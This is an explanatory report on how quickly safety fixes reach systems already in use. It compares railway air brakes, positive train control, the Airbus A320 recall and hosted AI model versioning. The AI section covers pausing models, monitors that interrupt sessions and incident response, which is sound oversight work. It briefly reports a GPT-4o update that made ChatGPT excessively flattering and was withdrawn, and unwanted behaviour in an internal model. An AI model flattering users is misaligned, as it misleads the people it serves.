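# How fast safety fixes reach systems already in use: physical retrofits, software updates and hosted AI models

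## How a safety fix reaches everything already in use

A safety fix is a change that stops a known failure from harming people. It does little until it reaches the installed base, which is all the units or deployments in use when the fix becomes available. The time this takes differs enormously between technologies. Air brakes let a driver in the locomotive brake the whole train at once, but American railways needed decades to equip their freight cars with them because workers had to bolt the equipment onto each car. A company that runs an AI chatbot on its own servers can change the software there once, and every user's next message goes to the changed version.

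AI developers rely on this contrast when they argue that they can release a system, watch how people use it and correct what goes wrong. But the contrast applies only to installing a fix. The company must first find the failure, then build and test a remedy, and some customers may deliberately keep using an older version of the model after the fix is released.

### The four stages of a fix

A safety fix passes through four stages. First, people notice the failure and agree to act on it. Second, engineers develop a fix. Third, they test it, and in regulated industries an authority has to approve it. Fourth, the fix spreads to the systems already in use. Agreeing to act can take decades by itself, as it did with positive train control, an American system that automatically brakes trains to prevent certain kinds of accident.

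Software and hardware fixes differ most in how they spread. To retrofit a fleet (fit new safety equipment to units already in service), the owner needs parts, labour and time out of service for every unit. The total cost is roughly F + cN, where F is the cost of designing and testing the fix, N is the number of units and c is the cost of fitting one. Workshops also have limited room, so a large fleet usually takes longer than a small one. For software, F may be just as high, but c is only the cost of making a copy, which is close to zero. A company that hosts its own product needs very few copies because it updates only its own servers, and it makes little difference whether a thousand people or a hundred million use them.

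The Airbus A320 recall of late 2025 falls between these extremes, since the fix was mostly software but airlines had to install it on each aircraft separately. On 30 October, a JetBlue jet flying from Cancun to Newark pitched downward without pilot input, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). Investigators found that one of the computers controlling the elevators and ailerons had malfunctioned, and Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. On 28 November, it asked airlines to act at once on about 6,000 aircraft. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported, fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

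So the alert came 29 days after the incident, and the fix reached nearly all affected aircraft about three days later. Development cannot have taken much of the 29 days, because the fix was "essentially a reverse of a recent update", according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), and airlines could load it in a few hours between flights. Most of the delay came from working out what had happened and deciding what to do about it.

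The fix was in substance the same for every aircraft, but it took longer to install on some. Early estimates in Fortune were that about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware and would stay grounded until they got it. The computer scientist Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, endorsed a simpler account, in which newer aircraft accept a download, while on older ones mechanics have to swap the computer to change its software.

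Airbus also had trouble identifying which jets needed the fix. Industry sources told ARY News (*6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*) that the manufacturer lacked full real-time knowledge of which software version each aircraft was running. The first alert had no serial numbers, and engineers took about a day to identify the individual jets affected. The host of an AI model can more easily tell where a fix is needed, because every request from a customer's program has to name the model to be used.

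### Coverage and exposure

Comparing a railway with a server takes a measure that works for both. Let t be the time since the fix became ready, and let coverage, C(t), be the share of use that the fix protects at time t. Coverage starts at or near 0 and reaches 1 if the fix eventually protects everything. Exposure, E, is the average time that a unit of use stays unprotected after the fix is ready:

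E = ∫ (1 − C(t)) dt, from t = 0 onwards.

The quantity 1 − C(t) is the share still unprotected at time t, and the integral adds up those shares over time. On a graph, E is the area between the coverage curve and the line at 100%.

The simplest case is even installation. Suppose a railway fits its whole fleet at a constant pace over 12 years, and every car does the same amount of work. Then C(t) = t/12, and

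E = ∫₀¹² (1 − t/12) dt = 12 − 6 = 6 years.

The first car gets its equipment immediately and the last one waits 12 years, so the average wait is 6. If installation proceeds evenly over T years, the exposure is T/2. Cars come close to this pattern when only new vehicles get a feature. A Cars.com article, *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012), compared sales of about 10 million new cars a year with some 240 million registered vehicles. Even if carmakers immediately made a new safety feature standard, it would take at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet, so the exposure would be around 12 years.

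Exposure depends on the pace of the work as well as the completion date. A railway that retrofits half its cars in the first two years and the other half over the next ten also finishes in year 12, but its exposure is 4 years. If it instead does nothing for ten years and then retrofits all its cars at an even rate over the last two, its exposure is 11 years.

Real curves tend to start slowly. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) covers electronic stability control, which helps keep a skidding car on course. Carmakers introduced it in model year 1995. It was standard or optional on 7% of registered vehicles in 2004 and on 80% in 2023, and the institute expects 95% in 2034. The United States has required it on new light-duty vehicles since September 2011, yet in 2023 a fifth of registered vehicles had never had it available,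 even as an option. Joining the percentages with straight lines gives a rough estimate of 21 years' exposure, which is probably low because some buyers will have declined the option.

Many systems may lack a safety feature that is available for them. The institute found that front automatic emergency braking was available on 36% of registered vehicles in 2023, but estimated that only 28% had it. Coverage means the share that have the feature, which here is 28%. It also depends on use, because a parked aircraft adds nothing to exposure, even if its software is old.

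E measures exposure only from the time the fix is ready, so the full wait from the first sign of failure to protection is E plus the time spent on detection, development and testing. Suppose those three stages take six months. If installation is spread evenly over 12 years, the average wait is six and a half years, and nearly all the worthwhile savings would come from faster installation. If installation takes a day, the average wait is about six months. Cutting installation to an hour would then save less than a day, so only faster detection, development or testing could shorten the wait much.

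### The argument for learning after release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of the optimistic argument iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what happens to improve the safeguards on the next one. When GPT-4 was its newest model, the company wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, makes the case more fully. It argues that if AI advances through a series of gradually more useful systems, deployment helps safety because each system in public use provides evidence about misuse and failure that theory would not have provided, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models or training methods may not carry over to later ones.

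Learning from failures in public use is tolerable if the company can stop each one soon after spotting it, but much harder to defend if a known failure goes on harming people for years. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), testing before release has to go together with close monitoring and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier version. The company describes doing this with a model that only its own staff could use. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. After trying out the new safeguards, it restored limited access.

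There are two main doubts about this: software shortens only some of the stages, and a harm may spread as fast as its fix.

OpenAI's own cycle illustrates the doubt about whether hosting speeds up every stage. A company can pause access almost immediately, but designing tests, retraining and checking the result are ordinary engineering work that hosting does not speed up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes an incident-response plan for hosted models that also combines fast and slow steps. Its tools range from blocking particular users and capping the number of requests, through filtering outputs and banning certain uses, to shutting the model down. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a company responds to misuse by capping requests per hour, then needs several months to identify the culprits and add further restrictions before it can lift the cap.

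They also expect companies to have trouble noticing problems and agreeing to act on them. Staff who monitor a widely used model may have more data than they can review, and people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too easily. Restricting a model can break the products that customers have built on it and send those customers to a competitor, which gives the company a reason to hesitate. However, a pause or a cap does protect people while engineers work on a fix. A railway could in principle have parked every unbraked car until it was fitted with brakes, but no railway would have accepted the expense.

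The doubt about speed arises because a faulty update travels by the same route as a repair. The A320 fix undid a recent update that had introduced the fault. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering to users. If a railway fits a defective part to its cars at an even rate over 12 years and someone notices the defect after a month, fewer than 1% of the cars have the part, whereas a defective update to a server can reach every user on the first day.

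Some automated failures also happen too fast for any human to respond. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Even a same-day fix would have come too late. The researchers suggest automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges and nuclear plants use.

Developers can also release more slowly. In 2026 OpenAI recommended starting with limited, monitored access, which gives up some of the speed of software so that a failure affects fewer people before anyone notices it. The idea is not new. In 2025 OpenAI contrasted iterative deployment with its caution over GPT-2, a 2019 model that it at first held back. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected in Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy-lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) that GPT-2 had also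 been released in increments, with lessons shared at each step. If he is right, iterative deployment included caution before release from the start, and being able to fix a model quickly afterwards is a poor reason to drop that caution.

### Hosted models and their versions

How fast a fix reaches users of an AI model depends on where the model runs and how customers ask for it. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A hosted model's weights stay on the servers of the provider or a cloud company, and customers reach the model over a network, often through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit by confining their plan to models whose developer controls access. This section therefore covers hosted models.

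Providers release a model in versions. A snapshot is a version whose weights do not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot, so software that calls the alias gets the new snapshot automatically. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, in its Claude documentation, has examples of both. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to one snapshot, with its date at the end, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation on, so a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but refers to a single snapshot.

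Pinning means continuing to call one specific snapshot. Customers do it so that their products behave consistently from day to day, and providers encourage it. In 2025 Anthropic advised customers to name specific versions in live products and use aliases only for experiments; it usually moved those aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the alias chat-latest moved to a newer snapshot on 24 November 2026. In the same entry, OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for live products instead.

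Whether a fix reaches a customer who has pinned a model version depends on which part of the system the provider changes. Anthropic does not alter the weights behind an existing name, so a fix that needs new weights comes out under a new name, and a customer who pins the old one does not get it. A provider can change the software around the weights for everyone, including safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs and can block them. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault in how the two models encoded images. It kept the same model names, so customers did not have to switch, but it recommended that those who relied on images rerun their own tests.

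Pinning ends when the provider withdraws the snapshot. Deprecation is the announcement of the withdrawal, retirement is the date after which requests to the model fail, and migration is moving an application to another version before that date. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster timetable. A small group of customers who stay pinned that long can greatly raise average exposure. Suppose 90% of a model's use moves to a repaired snapshot on the first day, while the other 10% stays on the old one for 180 days. Average exposure is then about 18 days, nearly all of it from the pinned 10%.

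## Air brakes on American freight trains, 1869 to 1910

In the 1870s, men stopped American freight trains by applying the brakes by hand from the roofs of the cars. George Westinghouse had patented an air brake in 1869 that the driver could work from the locomotive, and nearly all passenger trains had air brakes by 1877. Freight trains did not catch up until about 1910, although the same companies ran both.

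### How the two brakes worked

Brakemen worked each car's hand brake from the top of the moving car (McDonald, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, 1993). Some fell, and others hit obstructions above the track. In 1889 these accidents killed 3.25 of every thousand American trainmen (train crews), according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Coupling, which meant stepping between moving cars to join or separate them, killed another 1.73. The death rate from all causes was 8.52 per thousand, twice the British figure. Aldrich attributes the gap partly to freight, which made up most American traffic and exposed crews to the dangers of both braking and coupling. Hand braking was also slow, and the long stopping distances led to many collisions, according to ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society.

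Westinghouse's first air brake sent compressed air down a pipe from the locomotive to push the brakes on. If the train broke in two, the pipe broke as well and the brakes could not work. He had solved this by 1873 with an automatic brake, according to HowStuffWorks' *Railroad Expansion*. Each car carries a reservoir of compressed air, a brake cylinder and a triple valve, and a "train pipe" joins all the cars to the locomotive. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) explains that pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off while the train is moving, and that the driver lets air out of the pipe to stop. The triple valve on each car reacts to the drop in pressure by letting air flow from the reservoir into the cylinder, which sets the brake. A broken hose also empties the pipe, so the brakes set automatically if the train comes apart.

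### Why passenger trains came first

According to Usselman, 92% of passenger cars and 95% of passenger locomotives had the automatic brake by 1889, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did.

Public pressure was part of the reason. Charles Francis Adams's 1879 account of railway accidents, reproduced by the Catskill Archive, describes wrecks at Angola and Port Jervis in which the trains ran on for at least half a mile with two derailed cars dragging behind. The Angola wreck of 1867 killed 42 people and made national news. Brakemen usually died one at a time, and their deaths cost the companies little. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost perhaps $200 before Congress tightened employers' liability in 1908, and about $2,000 afterwards.

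Passenger trains were also easier to equip. In 1889 the country had 25,665 passenger cars and slightly over a million freight cars. Freight cars also travelled over other companies' lines, which Usselman regards as an obstacle that the passenger business did not face. After a railway paid for a brake, the car might spend months on a line whose locomotives could not operate the brake.

Even on a locomotive that could work it, one braked car in an unbraked train was almost worthless. The pipe has to run unbroken from the locomotive, so a car without one cuts off every car behind it. Suppose that a share p of all cars have brakes and that crews make up trains at random. The first car has a working brake with probability p. The second has one only if both cars have brakes, which has probability p², and so on down the train. In a long train the average number of working brakes is therefore

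p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p).

A car's air brakes worked only if every car between it and the locomotive was also equipped. If cars were coupled in random order, a long train would average less than 0.1 cars with working brakes when 8% of all cars were equipped, one at 50%, and nine at 90%. Crews could get more working brakes by moving the equipped cars to the front, but sorting took time in the yard. The first companies to buy air brakes would therefore get little benefit until most of the others had bought them too.

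Railways also risked buying the wrong brake. New designs kept appearing in the 1880s, including some that used chains or sent the braking force through the couplers, and cars with different systems might not work together. Usselman argues that most railways equipped their freight trains only after they had found ways to act as an industry, which meant giving up some of their traditional freedom to choose their own technology. They worked together through the Master Car-Builders' Association, which set common standards for cars.

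A simpler economic explanation is that the brakes were a poor investment. Usselman discusses research that found they raised productivity much less than steel rails did and suggested that railways were rational to wait. He grants that this may be right in hindsight, but he doubts that economics alone can explain the delay, because the managers' letters and public debates show that they did not know at the time what the brakes would save them.

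Some railways bought air brakes early for particular kinds of freight. The Pennsylvania Railroad put them on cars for livestock, a valuable cargo. According to historical notes published by Stanford University, the Central Pacific sometimes attached cars of fruit, salmon and silk to its passenger trains in the early 1870s. By then the Union Pacific required air brakes on every car in a passenger train.

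### The brake trials of 1886 and 1887

The Catskill Archive account also describes British trials at Newark in which the automatic brake clearly beat seven competitors, but each train there had only 13 cars. American freight trains could be several times as long. History Nebraska's *Air Brakes* recounts a Nebraska newspaper's report from May 1884 of an experimental air-braked freight train of more than 20 cars on its way from Chicago to Denver. The newspaper called it the first of its kind, although several western railways were already adopting the brake for freight by then.

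The Master Car-Builders' committee on brakes tested the competing designs in the Burlington trials of 1886 and 1887. Menrva Books (2012) reprints part of an old account of them. In one test, the crew separated a 25-car train behind the thirteenth car to see how the two halves would stop. Only the Westinghouse and Eames companies could enter, because the other designs could not brake a detached section. In one Eames run, the driver did not hold off the front half's brakes because of a misunderstanding over orders, and the rear half ran into it and damaged two cars. The competitors' drivers most dreaded a two-mile downhill run with 50 cars, half of them loaded, in which they had to slow the train from 20 miles per hour to 15 and keep it there.

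The trials exposed a serious fault in the Westinghouse brake. Air left the pipe only at the front, so the pressure at the rear fell long after the front cars had begun to brake. The rear cars, still rolling freely, ran into the ones ahead. Officials of three western railways had already written to the Burlington company about shocks in their own trains.

Westinghouse had a remedy by the autumn of 1887. He enlarged the pipe and altered the triple valve so that, in an emergency stop, each car released air from the pipe straight into its own brake cylinder. This sent a pressure wave down the train almost at once, setting off each valve as it passed. That November, the Bee Line railway tested 25 new freight cars with Westinghouse brakes near Cleveland. According to a newspaper report on ExplorePAHistory, the train stopped several times from 20 miles per hour within half a dozen car lengths.

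### How fast the brakes spread

The safety fix for long freight trains was therefore ready in late 1887. Figures for its adoption come from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, as reported in later publications, including Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, Chest of Books' *Railway Equipment* and a report in Utah Digital Newspapers whose figures are probably for 1896. Some of the figures cover only freight cars, and others cover all rolling stock.

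| Year | Vehicles counted | Share with train brakes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Freight cars | Under 8% | Usselman |
| 1889 | All cars and locomotives | Under 12% | Webb |
| About 1896 | Freight cars | About 30% | Utah Digital Newspapers |
| 1903 | All cars and locomotives | 81% | Chest of Books |
| 1910 | Freight cars | 98.7% | Webb |

The exposure, or average wait, was about 11 years from late 1887, estimated by joining these points with straight lines and treating the 1903 figure as if it covered only freight cars. This estimate is rough because it gives every car equal weight and ignores the growth of the fleet.

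The Northern Pacific was far ahead of other railroads. By 1891, 75 to 80% of its freight cars had air brakes, according to notes from Stanford University that cite later books by Usselman and Aldrich. Usselman, citing trade-press reports from 1883, lists it with the Central Pacific, Union Pacific and Santa Fe among the western companies that adopted the brake for freight. The Northern Pacific therefore took perhaps eight years to equip most of its freight cars.

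This fits his account of the exchange problem. Common ownership made it easier for the western companies to act at the same time, so a railway that bought brakes could expect its neighbours to have them too. The western lines began adopting brakes before the 1887 improvement, which suggests that neither cost nor the trouble with long trains ruled out early adoption. But these lines crossed mountains, where a train that cannot control its speed downhill is especially dangerous, so they benefited more from brakes than a railway on the plains would. It is unclear from the Northern Pacific's record how much of its lead came from coordination and how much from gradients.

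### The Safety Appliance Acts

Several states had passed railway safety laws by the mid-1880s, but their requirements conflicted. The Commission's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, showed how dangerous coupling and riding freight cars were, and Congress acted on 2 March 1893. The U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* gave companies engaged in interstate commerce until 1 January 1898. From then on, each train had to have a "sufficient number" of braked cars for the driver to control its speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. (McDonald gives 1 July 1895 as the deadline for the whole act, but that date applied only to handholds and the height of the couplings.)

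The act also let a railway that had equipped enough of its own cars refuse cars without compatible brakes from other companies. This gave those companies a reason to install brakes even if they expected no benefit on their own lines. The fine was $100 per violation, and the Commission could extend the deadline for good cause.

The Commission extended the deadline twice, first to 1 January 1900. On 21 December 1899 it added seven months, as Monthly Catalog's *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time* records. Shortly after the original deadline, Railroad Gazette's *Safety Appliances on Cars and Engines* reported that the Commission's returns up to 1897 listed only 42 companies with all their cars and engines equipped. The railways had asked for more time because of the depression of the mid-1890s. They could not afford to take the unequipped cars out of service, according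 to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*. A century later, railways also won extra time to install positive train control.

The 1893 act required automatic couplers on every car but brakes only on a "sufficient number" of cars. By June 1903, 98.5% of cars and locomotives had the couplers, while 81% had train brakes. A second act in 1903 required brakes on at least 50% of the cars in each train and let the Commission raise that minimum. The Commission raised it to 75% in November 1905 and 85% in June 1910.

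These minimums were below the share of vehicles that already had brakes, so they pushed railways more to use the brakes they owned than to buy new ones. The Commission's *Railroads owning 500 freight cars or more, by groups* (1905) listed each company's share of cars equipped with air brakes alongside the percentage of air-braked cars in its trains.

### Deaths and injuries

Aldrich's figures separate the two dangers only roughly. His braking category consists of falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions, which could also happen to men who were on the roof for reasons other than braking.

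| Deaths per thousand American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Between 1889 and 1901 the death rate from braking fell by 38% and the rate from coupling fell by 55%. Couplers reached almost every car sooner than air brakes did, which may explain some of the difference. But most of the fall in braking deaths came before 1895, when well under a third of freight cars had air brakes. Lighter traffic during the depression may have contributed to the fall. The death rate from all other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54 per thousand, so the overall rate fell by only 14%.

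McDonald gives figures for coupling accidents over a longer period. These accidents killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753 in 1893. In 1908 they killed 198 and injured 3,116, although the number of trainmen had grown by more than half. Per trainman, deaths fell by 59% and injuries by 77%. McDonald credits the acts for the decline, but deaths had already dropped to 181 in 1894, nearly four years before the original deadline.

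Railway workers as a whole saw no comparable improvement. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a chapter of a later study of railway safety, puts deaths at 0.23% of the workforce in 1902, 0.22% in 1910 and 0.10% in 1923. Air brakes could not prevent most causes of death in railway work, and safer braking may also have encouraged companies to run heavier and faster trains. Webb wrote that operating very heavy freight trains at almost any speed would be "absolutely unsafe" without air brakes.

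### Where the time went

The four stages of a fix overlapped here. Agreeing to act took from 1869 until about 1884, when the Master Car-Builders' committee took up the question under a new chairman, and Congress did not agree until 1893. Westinghouse had developed the automatic brake by 1873, and he developed the version for long trains in 1886 and 1887, during testing. Installation lasted from 1888 to about 1910.

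Two of the delays were physical. The pressure drop moved slowly along a long train, a problem that took a little over a year to fix after the trials exposed it. Railways also had to fit brakes to more than a million cars. In the year to June 1903, they added 155,414 vehicles with train brakes, some of them presumably new. At that pace, they could have equipped all 1.23 million freight cars of the mid-1890s in about eight years, which would have cut the exposure from 11 years to four.

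On this estimate, around seven years of the average wait had other causes. Companies had little reason to fit the brakes before others did, the 1893 act gave them almost five years to comply, and the Commission extended the deadline by another 31 months. Only the extensions could be partly excused by the physical work, because a car earns nothing while it is in the workshop.

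## Positive train control in the United States, 1969 to 2020

Positive train control (PTC) automatically brakes a train to prevent collisions with other trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into a stretch where people are working on the track, and movement through a switch set the wrong way. Federal investigators first called for something like it after a collision in 1969. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020. Much of PTC is software, but that software had to run on thousands of locomotives and work with equipment beside the track, so installing it involved some of the same difficulties as fitting air brakes.

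### How the system stops a train

PTC has more than 20 major components, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some are on the locomotive, some beside the track and some in a central office. They work together roughly as follows:

1. A computer on the locomotive works out where the train is. The largest freight railways chose a system called I-ETMS, which uses GPS. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, uses a different one between Boston and Washington, which reads transponders fixed in the track.
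2. The computer looks up that position in a database describing the track and the equipment along it.
3. Trackside units report by radio how the signals and switches ahead are set. A central server, known as the back office, supplies speed restrictions and the limit of how far the train may go.
4. The computer calculates a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop or slow down in time.
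5. If the train is getting too close to the curve, the computer warns the driver. If the driver does not slow down, it applies the brakes.

The simplest braking curve assumes that the train slows at a steady rate a. The highest safe speed at a distance d from the stopping point is then v = √(2ad). A train that loses 0.1 metres per second of speed every second needs about 3.6 kilometres to stop from 60 miles per hour, but only 0.9 kilometres from 30. A real train's stopping distance also depends on the gradient, the wear on the brakes, the grip of the wheels, and the train's weight and its distribution among the cars. Large freight trains can need several miles to stop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). The train runs past the signal if the software overestimates the brakes, while underestimating them slows trains needlessly and reduces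 the traffic the line can carry.

The braking calculation, the track database and the back-office server are all software, but a railway could not just copy another railway's system. Each railway had to map its own track and connect the server to its own systems for dispatching trains and managing crews. Each also needed radios, trackside units and onboard computers before the software could work.

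### From Darien to Chatsworth

Simpler forms of automatic braking had existed for decades by 1969. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered 49 railways to fit automatic stop or speed-control devices on about 5,000 miles of track. From 1947 it required such devices, or signals repeated inside the driver's cab, only where trains ran at 80 miles per hour or more.

On 20 August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, after a driver failed to stop at a red signal. Four people died and 43 were injured, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). The NTSB investigates transport accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015) dates the NTSB's first recommendation on train control to 1969, while the Congressional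 Research Service gives 1970. The formal recommendation, R-70-20, probably dates from 1970. In it, the NTSB asked only for a study of whether regulators could feasibly require automatic control at places where passenger trains have to meet other trains.

In the 1980s, the railways' trade body, the Association of American Railroads, worked on a radio-based train control system, and Burlington Northern and the electronics company Rockwell developed another that would locate trains by GPS. The industry abandoned both systems, which were technical successes but worked only on lines with signals throughout and did not look economical for the whole country.

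In 1990 the NTSB put automatic train control on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. After a collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people in 1996, the board urged the Federal Railroad Administration, which had taken over safety regulation from the Commission, to require the technology on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger trains. The administration replied in 1998 that the cost might make railways cut passenger services, which would push travellers towards less safe transport. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits, though it expected PTC to become more affordable.

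PTC's estimated costs still far exceeded its safety benefits after Congress acted. In 2009 the administration estimated that PTC would cost over $10 billion to install. Maintenance alone would cost $850 million a year, more than nine times the $90 million a year that PTC would save by preventing accidents. The savings were small because the accidents PTC can prevent are rare. In the ten years to February 2016, 95% of the 7,695 deaths on American railways were of trespassers or people at road crossings, and PTC prevents neither kind. The administration also projected $4 billion a year in business benefits, but these depended largely on a more elaborate system, with a central computer tracking every train, which the railways were not installing.

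Support in Congress was nevertheless growing before the accident usually credited with prompting the law. In 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked train, and escaping chlorine killed nine people. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2007 that would have required PTC on the largest freight railways' track by the end of 2014. The Senate passed a narrower bill in August 2008, with a deadline of 2018.

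On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train and a Union Pacific freight train collided on a single track in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. According to the Belfer Center, the dispatcher had set the switches to send the freight train into a siding, which turned the commuter train's signal red, but the commuter driver went past it. The freight crew braked when they came out of a tunnel and saw the other train, but it was too late. The NTSB concluded that the commuter driver had missed the signal because he was texting, and that the lack of PTC had contributed to the crash. President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later, giving the railways until 31 December 2015 to install PTC.

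### Three deadlines

The law covered main lines with regular passenger service, as well as busy freight lines that carried poisonous gases. These lines came to about 70,000 miles at first. The Federal Railroad Administration reduced the total to about 60,000 after the Association of American Railroads sued over the rules for exempting track.

By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed expected to finish between one and five years late. Eight people had died that May when an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the limit. In October, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had by then installed all their hardware, obtained their radio spectrum and made enough progress in testing.

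Only four railways reported meeting every requirement by the end of 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*. They were Metrolink, the North County Transit District in southern California, the Port Authority Trans-Hudson line between New York and New Jersey, and the Portland & Western Railroad. Nearly all the others asked for more time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the last deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

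The table shows how quickly the railways switched on positive train control. The figures come from the railways' own reports to the regulator, as published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), the trade magazine Progressive Railroading (*FRA*, 2018), and the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) in its progress report on the fourth quarter of 2019.

| End of year | Route miles in operation | Freight share | Passenger share | Source |
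|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10,163 | 16% | 24% | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| 2017 | Not given | 56% | 24% | Progressive Railroading |
| 2018 | 45,933 | 83% | 30% | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| 2019 | 55,601 | 98.7% (largest railways only) | 54.7% (commuter railways only) | Federal Railroad Administration |
| 2020 | 57,536 | 100% | 100% | Federal Railroad Administration |

More than 60% of the mileage went into operation in 2017 and 2018. Exposure, the average wait once a fix is ready, is hard to calculate here because the railways were still developing PTC while they installed it. Measured from the 2008 law instead, and assuming the mileage in operation grew steadily between totals, the average wait for a required mile was about eight and a half years.

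Work on the equipment had started much earlier. GAO reported that freight railways had fully or partly equipped 2,623 locomotives in 2011 and 13,110 by the end of 2014. At the end of 2018, 91% of passenger locomotives had PTC, but it was operating on only 30% of passenger route miles.

Route miles also overstate how much traffic PTC protected. Railways often run trains as tenants on track owned by another company, the host. By the end of 2019, PTC was operating on 96.3% of the required mileage, but the host's and tenant's systems worked together in only 38% of the 229 cases where they had to.

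### What it cost

According to Mass Transit's *FRA* (2020), the seven largest freight railways spent nearly $11.5 billion on PTC, a figure from the Association of American Railroads, and commuter railways spent an estimated $4 billion. Their combined spending was about $270,000 per route mile. Federal grants and loans provided $3.4 billion, some of which is presumably included in the commuter railways' spending.

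Trackside and locomotive equipment may have accounted for less than half the cost of PTC. The Congressional Research Service gives approximate prices of $50,000 per mile for trackside equipment on a new line and $55,000 per locomotive. At those prices, equipping 57,536 miles and the roughly 22,600 locomotives that needed PTC would have cost a little over $4 billion, about a quarter of the total. The rest would have had to cover software, servers, radio networks, testing and training, plus any extra expense of working on lines already in use. The comparison is rough because actual equipment prices may have been much higher, but it suggests that PTC had large fixed costs, as software does, in addition to the cost of equipping each mile and locomotive.

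### Why installation took twelve years

Some PTC components existed in 2008, but nobody had designed or tested them to work together in such a system. The back-office server for I-ETMS was especially late. In 2013 the railways expected a final version in 2014, but it was still in testing in 2015. Four of the five railways that told GAO they would finish their own lines by 2015 were not using I-ETMS.

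Testing repeatedly revealed defects. One small railway said it had found thousands. In the year before GAO's report, laboratory tests revealed two safety-critical defects in the onboard software, and trials on trains in normal service had to stop. Changing one component could also mean changing and retesting others. To save time, some railways installed hardware before the software was finished, which added risks. Finding time on the track was also difficult. One commuter railway with a single track could install equipment only on Sundays and in four-hour periods at night.

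PTC also needed radio frequencies, which were often already licensed to others. Some licence holders were using their frequencies and would not sell or lease them, and others asked for terms that the railways considered unfair. The largest freight railways formed a consortium to buy licences, but in April 2015 more than half the commuter railways still lacked the frequencies they needed.

The Federal Communications Commission has to review how antenna structures may affect the environment and historic sites, including places sacred to Native American tribes. In 2013 it learned that freight railways had put up about 10,000 antenna poles without this review, and it asked them to stop. In 2014 it agreed a faster procedure with the railways and let them use the existing poles. The railways told GAO that the episode had delayed them by at least a year.

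Few companies could supply the technology. Two made the back-office servers, two made the onboard computers and three made the trackside equipment. These suppliers gave most of their attention to large railways, and one smaller railway could not get them to return its calls until a large railway intervened. A commuter railway received bids at four times its estimate and had to start again. Five of the 13 commuter railways GAO interviewed said they were short of money, but none of the large freight railways did.

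PTC compatibility was a more complicated version of the problem railways had faced in exchanging air-braked cars. A tenant's locomotive is protected only if the host has equipped the track and both systems use the same messages. One large freight railway had 260 tenants and had to decide case by case which of them needed to install PTC. By May 2015 it had identified four that did and still had more to assess.

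Finally, the regulator had to approve each railway's safety plan, which could run to over 5,000 pages. The regulator took about seven months to review the first plan, and in 2015 it had 13 technical staff for PTC. The railways were also slow to submit their plans, and only three of the 38 required had arrived by that August.

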